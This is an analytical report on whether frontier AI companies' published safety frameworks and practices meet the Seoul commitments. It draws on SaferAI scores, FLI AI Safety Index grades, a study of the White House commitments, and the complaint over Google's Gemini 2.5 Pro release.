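| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Which dangers the company looks for, and how each could lead to harm | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk the company accepts, and its thresholds | 17% | 39% | 22 |
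| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who advises and who checks | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Overall | | 18% | 54% | 36 |

The ceiling is probably a little too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each of the 65 criteria also picks up any scores that were too generous. G42 affects the ceiling less than might be expected, since the published weights still give about 52% without it. It is harder to tell whether companies carry out the best practices in their documents. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. SaferAI suggests that the leading developers could learn from these companies, but also that companies with less advanced models may find it easier to publish ambitious policies because they face less pressure to carry them out.

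Small differences in rank mean little. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI comes entirely from governance, and OpenAI leads by 33% to 29% on the average of the other three dimensions. Meta's place above Google DeepMind also depends on the scoring method. AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's scorecard of companies' wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead because its framework had more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models, while Google's relied more on optional wording.

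### From quoted text to score: risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept. SaferAI's glossary gives the example of a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. Every company scored below 25% on the risk tolerance criteria, and Amazon scored 7%.

Amazon's framework doesn't state a risk tolerance. It comes closest when it describes capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks", with one threshold for each type of danger. For weapons, the threshold is a model that gives a non-expert enough extra help to "reliably produce and deploy" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. SaferAI treated this as an implied tolerance and gave the framework 25% for describing one in words. To score higher, Amazon would have to state how much harm it was willing to risk, separately from what a model can do.

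Amazon scored 0% on two more criteria, one for giving the probability of each harmful scenario and the other for expressing the tolerance fully as probability multiplied by severity. The average of 25%, 0% and 0% is about 8%, which counts for 80% of the total. The remaining 20% is for consulting the public or regulators about the tolerance and for justifying any departure from other industries' norms. Amazon scored 0% on these too, so its total is 7%.

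Meta did best, with 22%. It scored 75% for its description in words, because it listed the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. It got 10% for probabilities and nothing for the rest. xAI scored 13%. It gave figures for misuse, more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but didn't say how likely such an event would have to be to be unacceptable.

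The weights explain much of this result. A company that perfectly described in words what it wanted to prevent, and provided nothing else, would score only about 27%. The scores below 25% therefore mean that no company said how probable a catastrophe it would tolerate, which the Seoul text doesn't ask for. They don't show that the companies said almost nothing about what they wanted to prevent.

### Room for discretion

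The criterion for halting is closer to what companies promised at Seoul. SaferAI looked for a policy to pause development or deployment whenever a company can't meet its own standard for safeguards, and a process for withdrawing models already in use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored 50%, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at its critical capability thresholds but did not cover withdrawing a released model. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which does not commit it to a shutdown.

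METR read some of the same texts differently. It credited Google DeepMind with conditions for halting both development and deployment, while SaferAI gave the company 10%. METR found no conditions for halting development in xAI's framework, yet SaferAI gave xAI 50%. The two groups' criteria differed slightly, since SaferAI also gave credit for pausing deployment. Even so, 50% looks generous for a promise worded with "may", given SaferAI's rule about optional wording.

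METR's inventory and the risk management scores agree much better on thresholds. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, the three companies without capability thresholds in METR's inventory, also had the lowest score, 10%, for describing thresholds in words. The other nine scored only 25% or 50%. One reason for the low scores is that companies used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much extra help to an attacker would count as meaningful.

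Even when a threshold is precise, the company's leaders usually make the final decision. OpenAI's framework makes the company's leadership responsible for "accepting residual risks". Anthropic left the "ultimate determination" to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees its framework.

Several companies also tied their safeguards to what competitors do. Google's and Meta's clauses were the most visible around the Paris deadline, but OpenAI and Anthropic had similar provisions. Anthropic wrote that if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

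Each company becomes part of the others' baseline, so if one lowers its safeguards, the extra risk from a second company doing the same looks smaller, and so on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Both arguments are plausible, and together they suggest that companies would need to coordinate to keep standards high.

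### Safeguards left for later

Many frameworks promise safeguards without specifying them. Anthropic described its existing protections for deployed models in detail, but for the next level up it mainly listed outcomes, such as "defense in depth". OpenAI listed "potential safeguards" without committing to them, and Google DeepMind listed measures that its response "may include". G42 defined measures for the first three of its four risk levels but not for the highest.

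Companies were more specific about security. Amazon spent nearly three pages on it and named the encryption standards it uses. The peer ceiling is 74% for security measures and 40% for safeguards against misuse, perhaps because security teams can borrow established methods. No company set a measurable standard for its misuse safeguards, such as blocking 99% of attempts to bypass a model's restrictions.

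The weakest part of risk treatment is protection against loss of control, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions and they can't reliably stop it. The median score was 6%. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches", and Anthropic promised to develop an "affirmative case" for safety but gave no plan for doing so.

Leaving out these details doesn't clearly breach commitment III. Nobody yet knows how to control a highly capable model that works against its developers, but a company could still say at what capability level it would need a solution and when it expects to have one. SaferAI gave credit for such plans, and no company scored above 25% for them.

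### Revisions that weakened commitments

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was working on the study. SaferAI compared the versions and also noted changes that had lowered OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores since their first frameworks.

| Company and versions | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Would have outside testers try to defeat its safeguards | "May" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications |
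| xAI, February to August 2025 | Would notify law enforcement immediately | "May notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Would update its safety case (its argument that a model is safe enough) through further testing | "May" update it "if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous speed-up | Compares the pace with "historical rates" |
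| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Named three internal councils that would review risks | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| OpenAI, first version to the 2025 version | Had a team process for finding new kinds of risk, and safety drills | Has neither |
| Anthropic, first version to version 2.2 | Planned for a pause in scaling up its models | Dropped the passage on planning |

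Anthropic also weakened the protection against insider theft required by its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, a week before it released Claude Opus 4, a model that had to meet the standard. SaferAI found no justification for the change. Because of the timing, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had learned that the standard was badly designed or had failed to meet it.

SaferAI's comparisons list only changes that lowered scores, so they don't give a balanced account of each revision. In version 3.0, for example, Google dropped its condition about other companies adopting similar protocols, but added a narrower provision that lets it consider how much risk its model adds compared with competitors' models.

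The findings on xAI need similar care. According to SaferAI, xAI's final framework omits specific capability thresholds that were in its February draft, but METR still counts xAI among the companies with thresholds. Changing a draft is also less serious than changing a policy already in force.

These unexplained revisions are the closest thing in the study to a broken Seoul promise, because companies had agreed to announce and explain any change of approach. Google DeepMind announced version 3.0 in a post titled "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework", but SaferAI found no clear justification for the passages that became weaker. SaferAI acknowledged that such changes might reflect learning, or that a company might have cut back its public text while keeping or improving its internal practice. Without a list of changes and reasons, readers can't tell whether either explanation is true.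 Anthropic showed that companies can give reasons when it explained at length why it dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026.

### Who checks the company

Banks and airlines usually have internal auditors who are independent of the managers taking the risks and check whether those managers follow the rules. Seven of the twelve AI companies scored 0% for internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its existing internal audits cover its framework. SaferAI couldn't tell, however, whether those audits examine the risks themselves or only whether staff followed procedure.

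Other internal checks were also rare. Anthropic was the only company to describe an executive risk officer in any detail. Only OpenAI and Naver described a board committee with clear oversight of AI risk, and each scored 90% for it. OpenAI also had a well-defined Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI's leadership could make decisions without it.

More companies mentioned outside reviewers. G42 scored 90% for promising annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic scored 75% for roughly annual reviews, which it limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had written the required safety report without judging whether the report was correct. No company promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

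Microsoft and Amazon scored only 25% and 21% in this dimension, although both are large companies with established corporate governance. SaferAI accepts that they may have stronger arrangements than their frameworks describe. That is less of an excuse when a framework is meant to reassure the public, because readers can't give credit for checks they don't know about.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as US and EU compliance deadlines approached. But it concluded that these still had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

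### Is aviation a fair standard?

SaferAI calls its benchmark "aspirational" and says that low scores may be natural in a young field. Aviation and nuclear power developed their methods over decades, often by learning from accidents. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also found that the field lacked clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk and linking them to what models can do.

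That defence is strongest for risk analysis, where the peer ceiling is only 39%. It is much weaker for governance, because other industries have long used internal auditors, risk officers and board committees, and the peer ceiling of 75% shows that some AI companies have already written such arrangements into their frameworks. SaferAI suggests that risk analysis may need new methods, while in governance companies may not have adopted methods that already exist. It also argues that AI companies can't safely wait to learn from accidents if some possible harms are irreversible.

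A less obvious weakness of the benchmark is that SaferAI, in effect, graded companies against its own proposal for a good framework. It took its criteria from a 2025 risk management framework by Siméon Campos and colleagues, and three of that paper's six authors also worked on the scoring study. SaferAI points out that many of the criteria also had broad support in a 2023 survey of experts and that some resemble provisions in the EU's code of practice, but it set the weights by its own judgment. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* is broader, with seven criteria and 21 indicators. SaferAI predicts that frameworks that do well on its criteria will also do well on such rubrics.

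The Seoul commitments never mention aviation standards, so falling short of those standards does not in itself breach the commitments. The table below matches some of SaferAI's criteria with the closest Seoul commitment. The medians come from the twelve companies' published scores.

| SaferAI criterion | Closest Seoul commitment | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol for deciding whether to proceed with a model | IV | 63% | 75% |
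| Telling the public which risks the models pose | VII | 50% | 75% |
| Precisely defined security measures | III | 38% | 90% |
| Thresholds described in words | II | 25% | 50% |
| Precisely defined safeguards against misuse | III | 25% | 50% |
| Policy to halt if safeguards fall short | IV | 25% | 50% |
| A named owner for each risk | VI | 10% | 75% |
| Internal audit | None | 0% | 50% |
| Internal process for finding unknown risks before release | None | 0% | 10% |
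| Tolerance expressed as probability times severity | None | 0% | 0% |

In this selection, the companies scored higher on practices related to their promises than on others. An overall score of 18% therefore overstates how far they fell short of the Seoul text. But they scored poorly on thresholds, safeguards and halting, all of which they had promised. A score of 25% means that a framework addresses a practice only partly and in little detail. That may be enough to meet a loosely worded commitment, but it gives the public little to hold the company to.

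A higher score wouldn't prove that a company was safe. SaferAI checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could define a threshold clearly but set it too high to catch a dangerous model, or hire auditors who lack the necessary expertise. It could also write an excellent policy and fail to follow it. Even with detailed criteria, reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%.

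Keeping 780 judgments up to date is difficult, and the revised study shows small signs of this. An appendix still contains praise for Google DeepMind for naming three internal councils, although version 3.0 of its framework removed them, according to the main text. The broad finding holds because no plausible correction would turn a median of 18% into a good score, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely heavily on any single number.

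### Internal tool or public commitment

SaferAI concludes that the frameworks, as written, are better suited to helping companies develop their own risk management than to holding them accountable. Flexible wording can help with the first purpose, because a company still learning how to test for dangerous capabilities may need to change its methods quickly. Some people in the field also argue that overly rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk.

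The same flexibility seriously weakens accountability. An outsider can't predict what the company will do, judge in advance whether its safeguards will be adequate, or show afterwards that it broke its policy. The Seoul commitments were meant at least partly to provide accountability, since they include promises of public transparency and thresholds that someone can assess.

Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer can now be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. This could encourage companies to promise less in their frameworks, because promising to do something creates a legal risk that they can avoid by saying they "may" do it. SaferAI acknowledges that detailed commitments can create liability, but argues that this is part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

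## What expert panels concluded about companies' safety practice

No company has scored above a C+ overall in any edition of the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade AI companies' safety practice for the Future of Life Institute. In the Winter 2025 edition, the last before the Delhi summit, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies a D or D-. SaferAI scored only what companies wrote in their frameworks, while the index also covers how companies test their models, how the models perform, and how companies treat staff who raise concerns. It therefore comes closer to judging conduct, although the experts work mostly from what companies choose to publish.

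### How a company gets its grade

The reviewers grade each company in six domains. The table shows the highest and lowest grades from Winter 2025.

| Domain | What reviewers look at | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests of current models for dangerous capabilities, including tests by outsiders | B (Anthropic, OpenAI) | D (four companies) |
| Current harms | Safety benchmark results, protection of safeguards, watermarks and user privacy | C+ (Anthropic) | F (xAI) |
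| Safety frameworks | Published policies on severe risks | C+ (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | F (DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud) |
| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities | D (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | F (the other five) |
| Governance and accountability | Company structure and protection for whistleblowers | B- (Anthropic) | D (four companies) |
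| Information sharing | Openness about models and incidents, and positions on regulation | A- (Anthropic) | D- (Meta) |

Each domain has several indicators, for a total of 35 in Winter 2025. The institute's staff collected evidence on each indicator from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent companies a 34-question survey about matters that companies rarely disclose, such as whistleblowing policies and the internal use of new models. The reviewers then had ten days to study about 70 pages of evidence, though each graded only the domains that matched their expertise.

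Reviewers give each company a letter grade in each domain, using a fixed standard rather than comparing companies with each other. They decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the letters to US grade points (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on down to 0 for an F), averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains. Anthropic's domain scores in Winter 2025 ranged from 1.22 for existential safety to 3.74 for information sharing. They averaged 2.67, just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-.

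A company's safety framework therefore counts for one sixth of its overall grade.

Most of the eight Winter 2025 reviewers were university researchers in machine learning or AI governance. They included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode, also took part. The institute said it had chosen people with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. It keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

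### Grades before Paris and before Delhi

The institute published the first edition on 11 December 2024, two months before the Paris summit. Six companies have appeared in every edition since, and all six signed the Seoul commitments. Each cell below gives the overall grade, then the safety framework grade.

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
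| Anthropic | C / D+ | C+ / C | C+ / C+ | C+ / B- |
| OpenAI | D+ / D- | C / C | C+ / C+ | C / C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ / D- | C- / D+ | C / C+ | C / C |
| Meta | F / F | D / D+ | D / D+ | D+ / C- |
| xAI | D- / F | D / D+ | D / D+ | F / D |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D / F | F / F | D / D- | D- / D- |

The F grades for frameworks in December 2024 did not mean that companies had missed the Seoul deadline, which was still two months away. Meta and xAI published their documents around the Paris summit, and both rose from F to D+ for frameworks in the next edition. This is the clearest effect of the Seoul deadline in the index. But xAI still had a D+ in Winter 2025, after it had replaced its draft with a finished framework.

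The first panel called for third parties to check every company's risk assessments and its compliance with its own framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Russell said in the institute's announcement that companies were doing a lot under the heading of safety, but that it was "not yet very effective". John McDermid, a professor who works on the safety of autonomous systems, called the low scores "not unexpected", according to the University of York's *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (2024).

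By July 2025, the Future of Life Institute had found substantive testing for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, at only three of seven companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta, xAI and Zhipu, three of the other four, had promised at Seoul to assess such risks. They may have run tests without reporting them, but if so, they had told the public very little about how they were keeping that promise. One reviewer had "very low confidence" that even the three companies with substantive testing were detecting dangerous capabilities early enough to prevent significant harm.

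Reporting had improved somewhat by Winter 2025. xAI and Zhipu had disclosed more about their risk assessments, and the reviewers praised Google DeepMind for extending its framework to cover harmful manipulation and misalignment. However, they considered Meta's threshold for adding safeguards too high.

The top rankings changed little in the latest edition, from July 2026. Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and the newly included Mistral failed. The reviewers also found that four of the leading companies had weakened their halt commitments.

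### Changes in method

Some of these movements may come from changes in the index. The number of indicators fell from 42 in the first edition to 33 in the second, then rose to 35 in the third and 37 in the fourth. The panel also changed each time, although Russell, Revanur, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj have served on all four panels.

The institute also changed how the panel reviewed safety frameworks. In Summer 2025 it gave reviewers SaferAI's assessment of each framework as evidence. In Winter 2025 it kept SaferAI's criteria but left all the scoring to the panel. The index and SaferAI's study are therefore based on the same view of what a good framework contains, so their agreement that the frameworks are weak counts for less than agreement between two unrelated methods would.

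Zhipu's overall score rose from 0.62 to 1.12 between the two 2025 editions, and DeepSeek's from 0.37 to 1.02, although neither company had published a framework. In that time the institute also began giving reviewers a summary of Chinese AI rules, and Zeng joined the panel. Some of the improvement was real, since Zhipu had disclosed more, but the published grades don't show how much came from these changes to the review.

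Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C in Summer 2026 because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is large enough to take more seriously, especially since the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company. But the institute had just added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, which may explain part of the fall.

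### What the Winter 2025 panel found about outside checks

The Winter 2025 reviewers concluded that the outsiders who examined companies' models were not truly independent. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI acknowledged restrictions on what external evaluators could publish before a model's release. Google DeepMind also said it paid its evaluators.

Companies in most industries pay their own auditors, so payment alone doesn't make an evaluation worthless. Payment is a bigger problem when the company also chooses the evaluator and controls what the evaluator may publish, because the public may then hear only the favourable results. The reviewers advised Google DeepMind to address both how it selects its evaluators and how it pays them.

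Zhipu had the most open arrangement for outside testers. It was the only company that let them publish their results without censorship, and it also had outsiders test models before using them widely inside the company. A count of frameworks would miss this, because Zhipu was the only one of the six signatories without a public framework.

No company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, in which someone checks whether the company's tests were sound and supported its conclusions. Testing a model directly is different, because an outside tester could find that the model gives little help with a biological weapon, for instance, without ever seeing the company's own experiments.

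The reviewers also described a "persistent gap" between companies' published frameworks and their actual safety practices. The institute's examples are a lack of independent oversight, unclear threat modelling, thresholds that nobody can measure, and safeguards without defined triggers. These are evidence that companies fell below the EU's code of practice, but not that any company broke its own policy by releasing a model its framework should have stopped.

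The institute's indicator for the Seoul commitments shows how hard it is to establish more than that. It recorded whether each company's framework was public and how far the company had put it into practice.

| Company | Public framework | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Substantially complete, by its own account |
| xAI | Yes | Substantially complete, by its own account |
| OpenAI | Yes | In progress |
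| Google DeepMind | Yes | Unclear |
| Meta | Yes | Unclear |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None found | In progress, by its own account |

Zhipu said in its survey reply that it had published a framework, but the institute couldn't find one online. Outsiders couldn't check xAI's claim about implementation with a similar search. The reviewers thought that xAI's thresholds did not clearly influence its decisions to release models, but this doesn't disprove the claim, because a company can fully carry out a policy that requires little. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

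### Why a low grade is not a breach

The index covers much that companies never promised at Seoul. For example, Anthropic's Winter 2025 grade for current harms was lower partly because the company had begun training on users' conversations by default in August 2025. That may justify a lower grade, but it is unrelated to the Seoul commitments.

It is less clear whether existential safety falls under the commitments, which cover severe risks in general but don't ask for a complete plan to control AI more capable than people. Without that domain, which has the worst results, Anthropic's Winter 2025 average would rise from 2.67 to 2.96, or a B-. The eight companies would stay in the same order, and none would gain more than one step on the grading scale, so the overall grades would still be low.

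Two of the graded companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, never signed the commitments. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that DeepSeek, Meta and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible. These grades do not show that the three companies broke the same promise, since Meta and xAI, unlike DeepSeek, had signed the commitments, and each had published a framework.

A higher grade doesn't prove that a company kept its promises either. In Summer 2026, Z.ai scored 0.88 overall and xAI scored 0.65, even though xAI had published the promised framework and Z.ai had not.

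The index also covered only seven of the twenty companies that made the promise, even after it added Mistral in 2026. No panel has graded the other thirteen, which include Amazon and Microsoft.

### An advocacy group as examiner

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and on its home page it promotes the index alongside its own declarations and invites readers to "take action". Axios noted that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers, including Russell, Krueger and Maharaj, share its concerns.

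The institute's campaigning overlaps with its grading especially clearly in one indicator. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public supported it. Two months later, it assessed companies partly on whether they had endorsed that statement. A company could reasonably reject such a ban and still keep its summit promises.

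This was only one of ten indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights it would account for less than 2% of the overall grade. The institute also publishes its evidence with links, so readers can check whether a company really lacks a whistleblowing policy or a framework, but not how severely each reviewer marked. The factual findings are therefore more reliable than the letter grades, which would be more persuasive if the panel had more varied views on AI risk.

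### Whether answering the survey helps

Answering the survey can help a company because taking part is itself an indicator and the answers can fill gaps in the public record. For example, Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy in Winter 2025, but it received the highest assessment for the quality of its policy because of the details it gave in the survey.

The 2026 results fit this pattern. Meta, which hadn't answered either survey in 2025, answered in 2026 and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI, which had answered both, didn't answer in 2026 and fell from fourth to seventh. Both changes have other plausible explanations; Meta's fuller framework, for example, could account for its rise. The pattern also had exceptions in Summer 2025, when Anthropic came first without answering and Zhipu failed despite answering.

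Rewarding disclosure makes sense for an index that is partly about transparency. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies and that their participation "shows that they care". Companies may also participate because they want a better grade. An unanswered survey is weak evidence about how safely a company builds its models.

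### Chinese companies and domestic rules

In summer 2025 the institute acknowledged that its method was "rather Western-centric". It gave companies credit for regulating themselves and sharing information, both of which are less common in Chinese corporate culture. China already had binding rules for generative AI, so a Chinese company might do something the law required and get little credit because it had not promised to do so voluntarily.

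The Winter 2025 edition partly corrected this by giving reviewers an explanation of the relevant Chinese laws, standards and drafts for each domain. The reviewers praised the binding requirements to label AI-generated content and report incidents, which gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability in some areas than Western ones had.

China's binding national rules still didn't explicitly address frontier risks. A draft standard in Shanghai listed dangers such as self-replication and help with biological weapons, but it was not in force.

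Giving companies credit for domestic rules has also made the framework grades harder to interpret. In Summer 2026, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- for safety frameworks without having published one, one step below xAI, which had. The Future of Life Institute said the two Chinese companies' grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies. DeepSeek is subject to the same rules but got an F, so the reviewers didn't give every company the same credit for them.

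The argument about different norms is also limited for Z.ai, because the company chose to sign the Seoul commitments. In Summer 2025 the institute told it to publish the framework it had promised there. Chinese regulation may be a good reason to give Z.ai a higher overall safety grade, but it doesn't fulfil that promise.

### Mistral's complaint about open models

Mistral, which came last in 2026, defended its open models to Axios, arguing that customers can build in the safety controls their work requires. It added that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is also a risk.

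The index does not automatically penalize open models. In Winter 2025 it counted releasing weights as support for outside safety research, although two reviewers questioned whether the benefits outweighed the dangers. Z.ai, which also releases downloadable models, scored more than twice as high as Mistral in 2026. Mistral has a stronger point about safeguards that only its customers can see, because an index based on company documents will miss them. But Mistral could have described those safeguards in the survey, which it didn't answer.

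## Whether companies did what they had promised

In the fullest study of whether AI companies kept their promises to governments, sixteen companies scored an average of 53%. The study covers an older set of promises, made to the White House from 2023 onwards. There appears to have been no comparably detailed study of whether companies kept the Seoul commitments by the time of the Delhi summit, so the rest of the evidence comes from individual cases, including Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

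### The White House promises as a proxy

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had made the eight White House commitments. Fifteen made them in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The study is a reasonable proxy for how well companies kept part of the Seoul promise, because the Seoul commitments overlap with the White House ones. AGORA's copy of the Seoul text has a list of best practices that repeats the eight White House commitments almost item by item, including red-teaming, protecting model weights and working on "the world's greatest challenges". Ten of the twenty Seoul signatories also made the White House promises, and neither text named anyone to check compliance.

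But the White House commitments contain no risk thresholds or promise to halt, so the study can't show whether companies kept those parts of the Seoul text. It also leaves out Mistral, xAI and the three Chinese signatories. Its evidence ends on 31 December 2024, six weeks before the Paris deadline.

Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a phrase from the White House text. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the phrase describes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion and blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording, such as a promise to "protect children".

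### What the scores show

These are the scores of the ten companies that also signed the Seoul commitments.

| Company | All 30 indicators | Model weight security (3 indicators) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 67% |
| Google | 77% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 67% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% |
| Meta | 67% | 0% |
| IBM | 53% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 0% |
| Cohere | 43% | 0% |
| Inflection | 37% | 0% |

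The ten averaged 63%, while the other six companies averaged less than 40%. The best figure for the overall average is 53%, although the paper's versions differ slightly. The abstract of the full version gives 53%, the abstract of the conference version gives 54%, and the results of both give 53.3%. The sixteen scores listed in the paper average only 52.5%, probably because of a misprint. If Adobe scored 50% and not the listed 36.7%, the scores would average 53.3% and would also match the published averages for two groups of companies.

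Companies scored lowest on model weight security. Eleven of the sixteen got zero, including five of the ten Seoul signatories. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results. Only 17% can be right, because eleven zeros and a top score of 67% limit the average to 21%. The table's 33% for Google and Amazon follows from the same arithmetic.

Some of the high scores are generous. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content was 92%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and mostly got these points automatically. Wang and colleagues also credited a company for a helpful step even if it did something else that worked against the promise. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

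Scores were much lower for promises that involved outsiders. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, because they had agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. Eight companies scored zero on encouraging third parties to report problems.

### Undisclosed or undone

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public document showing that the company had done what it promised. The company may have done nothing, or may have done the work without publishing an account of it. Only one of the eight White House commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have fully kept its promise to protect its model weights and still scored zero on it.

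Companies also have good reason to keep some security details secret, since a full description would help a thief, but this doesn't justify saying nothing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all described some of their protections, and a company can usually say that it has a programme to detect insider threats without explaining how to evade it.

Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what they published about themselves, excluding leaks, news reports and outside analysis. This made the comparison fairer, but it also means that the scores measure documented claims and don't prove what companies did.

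The zeros are hard to interpret. Meta, Cohere and Nvidia got zero for weight security at the end of 2024, but by March 2025 METR had found that all three covered it in their safety frameworks. They may have improved their security in those months, or they may have written down what they were already doing. The Seoul deadline probably prompted the disclosure, but it isn't possible to tell from the documents whether it changed anything else.

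Secrecy is harder to defend under the Seoul commitments because companies promised in commitment VII to be transparent with the public about how they carry out the others, with exceptions for risk and commercial sensitivity. A company could therefore do all the safety work it had promised and still break its word by not telling the public about it. The complaint against Google was mainly about this failure to disclose.

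### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The activist group PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, accused the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. Sixty UK parliamentarians backed the accusation on 29 August 2025, and the group's site now lists 63 signatories. The dates below come mainly from PauseAI's background document for the letter, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, and from TIME, which had the letter before publication.

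| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, with no safety report |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini said the company had tested the model but had not published a report because the release was experimental |
| 9 April | Google did not answer a reporter's questions about whether the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had tested it |
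| 16 April | Google published a short model card, a document describing a model and its testing, which did not mention outside testers |
| 28 April | Google added 17 pages on specific evaluations and mentioned outside testers without naming them |
| 29 August | Google named three outside testers and said it had given the institute the model, but only after the March release |

The parliamentarians relied mainly on commitment VIII, under which companies explain how outsiders, "if at all", take part in assessing their models. They also cited the promises to assess risks before deployment and to be transparent with the public. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), a Google spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. The spokesperson also said its models undergo "rigorous safety checks",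 including by the UK institute and other third parties.

Google's defence that the model was experimental is weak. The company said it used experimental releases to collect feedback from a limited group before a full launch. But within days it had offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. The parliamentarians argued that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed "in every meaningful sense". The Seoul text doesn't define deployment, but the parliamentarians were using the word in its ordinary sense.

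Even so, the wording gives little support to most of the complaint. In commitment I, Google promised to assess the model before deploying it, but not to publish the assessment by then. The company said that it had run internal tests before release, and no public evidence contradicts this. It had to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so giving the UK institute the model after release was not a clear breach, though the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to release. Commitment VII and the promise to report what a model can and can't do set no deadline, so a report that reached the public three to five weeks late could still comply.

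The charge is strongest under commitment VIII. For the first month, Google didn't say whether outsiders had tested the model. From 28 April it acknowledged outside testers but didn't name them. PauseAI found no names in the technical reports Google published up to June. The UK institute's role became public only when TIME asked about it, five months after the release. Google can't easily argue that the names were too sensitive to publish, since it then gave them to TIME.

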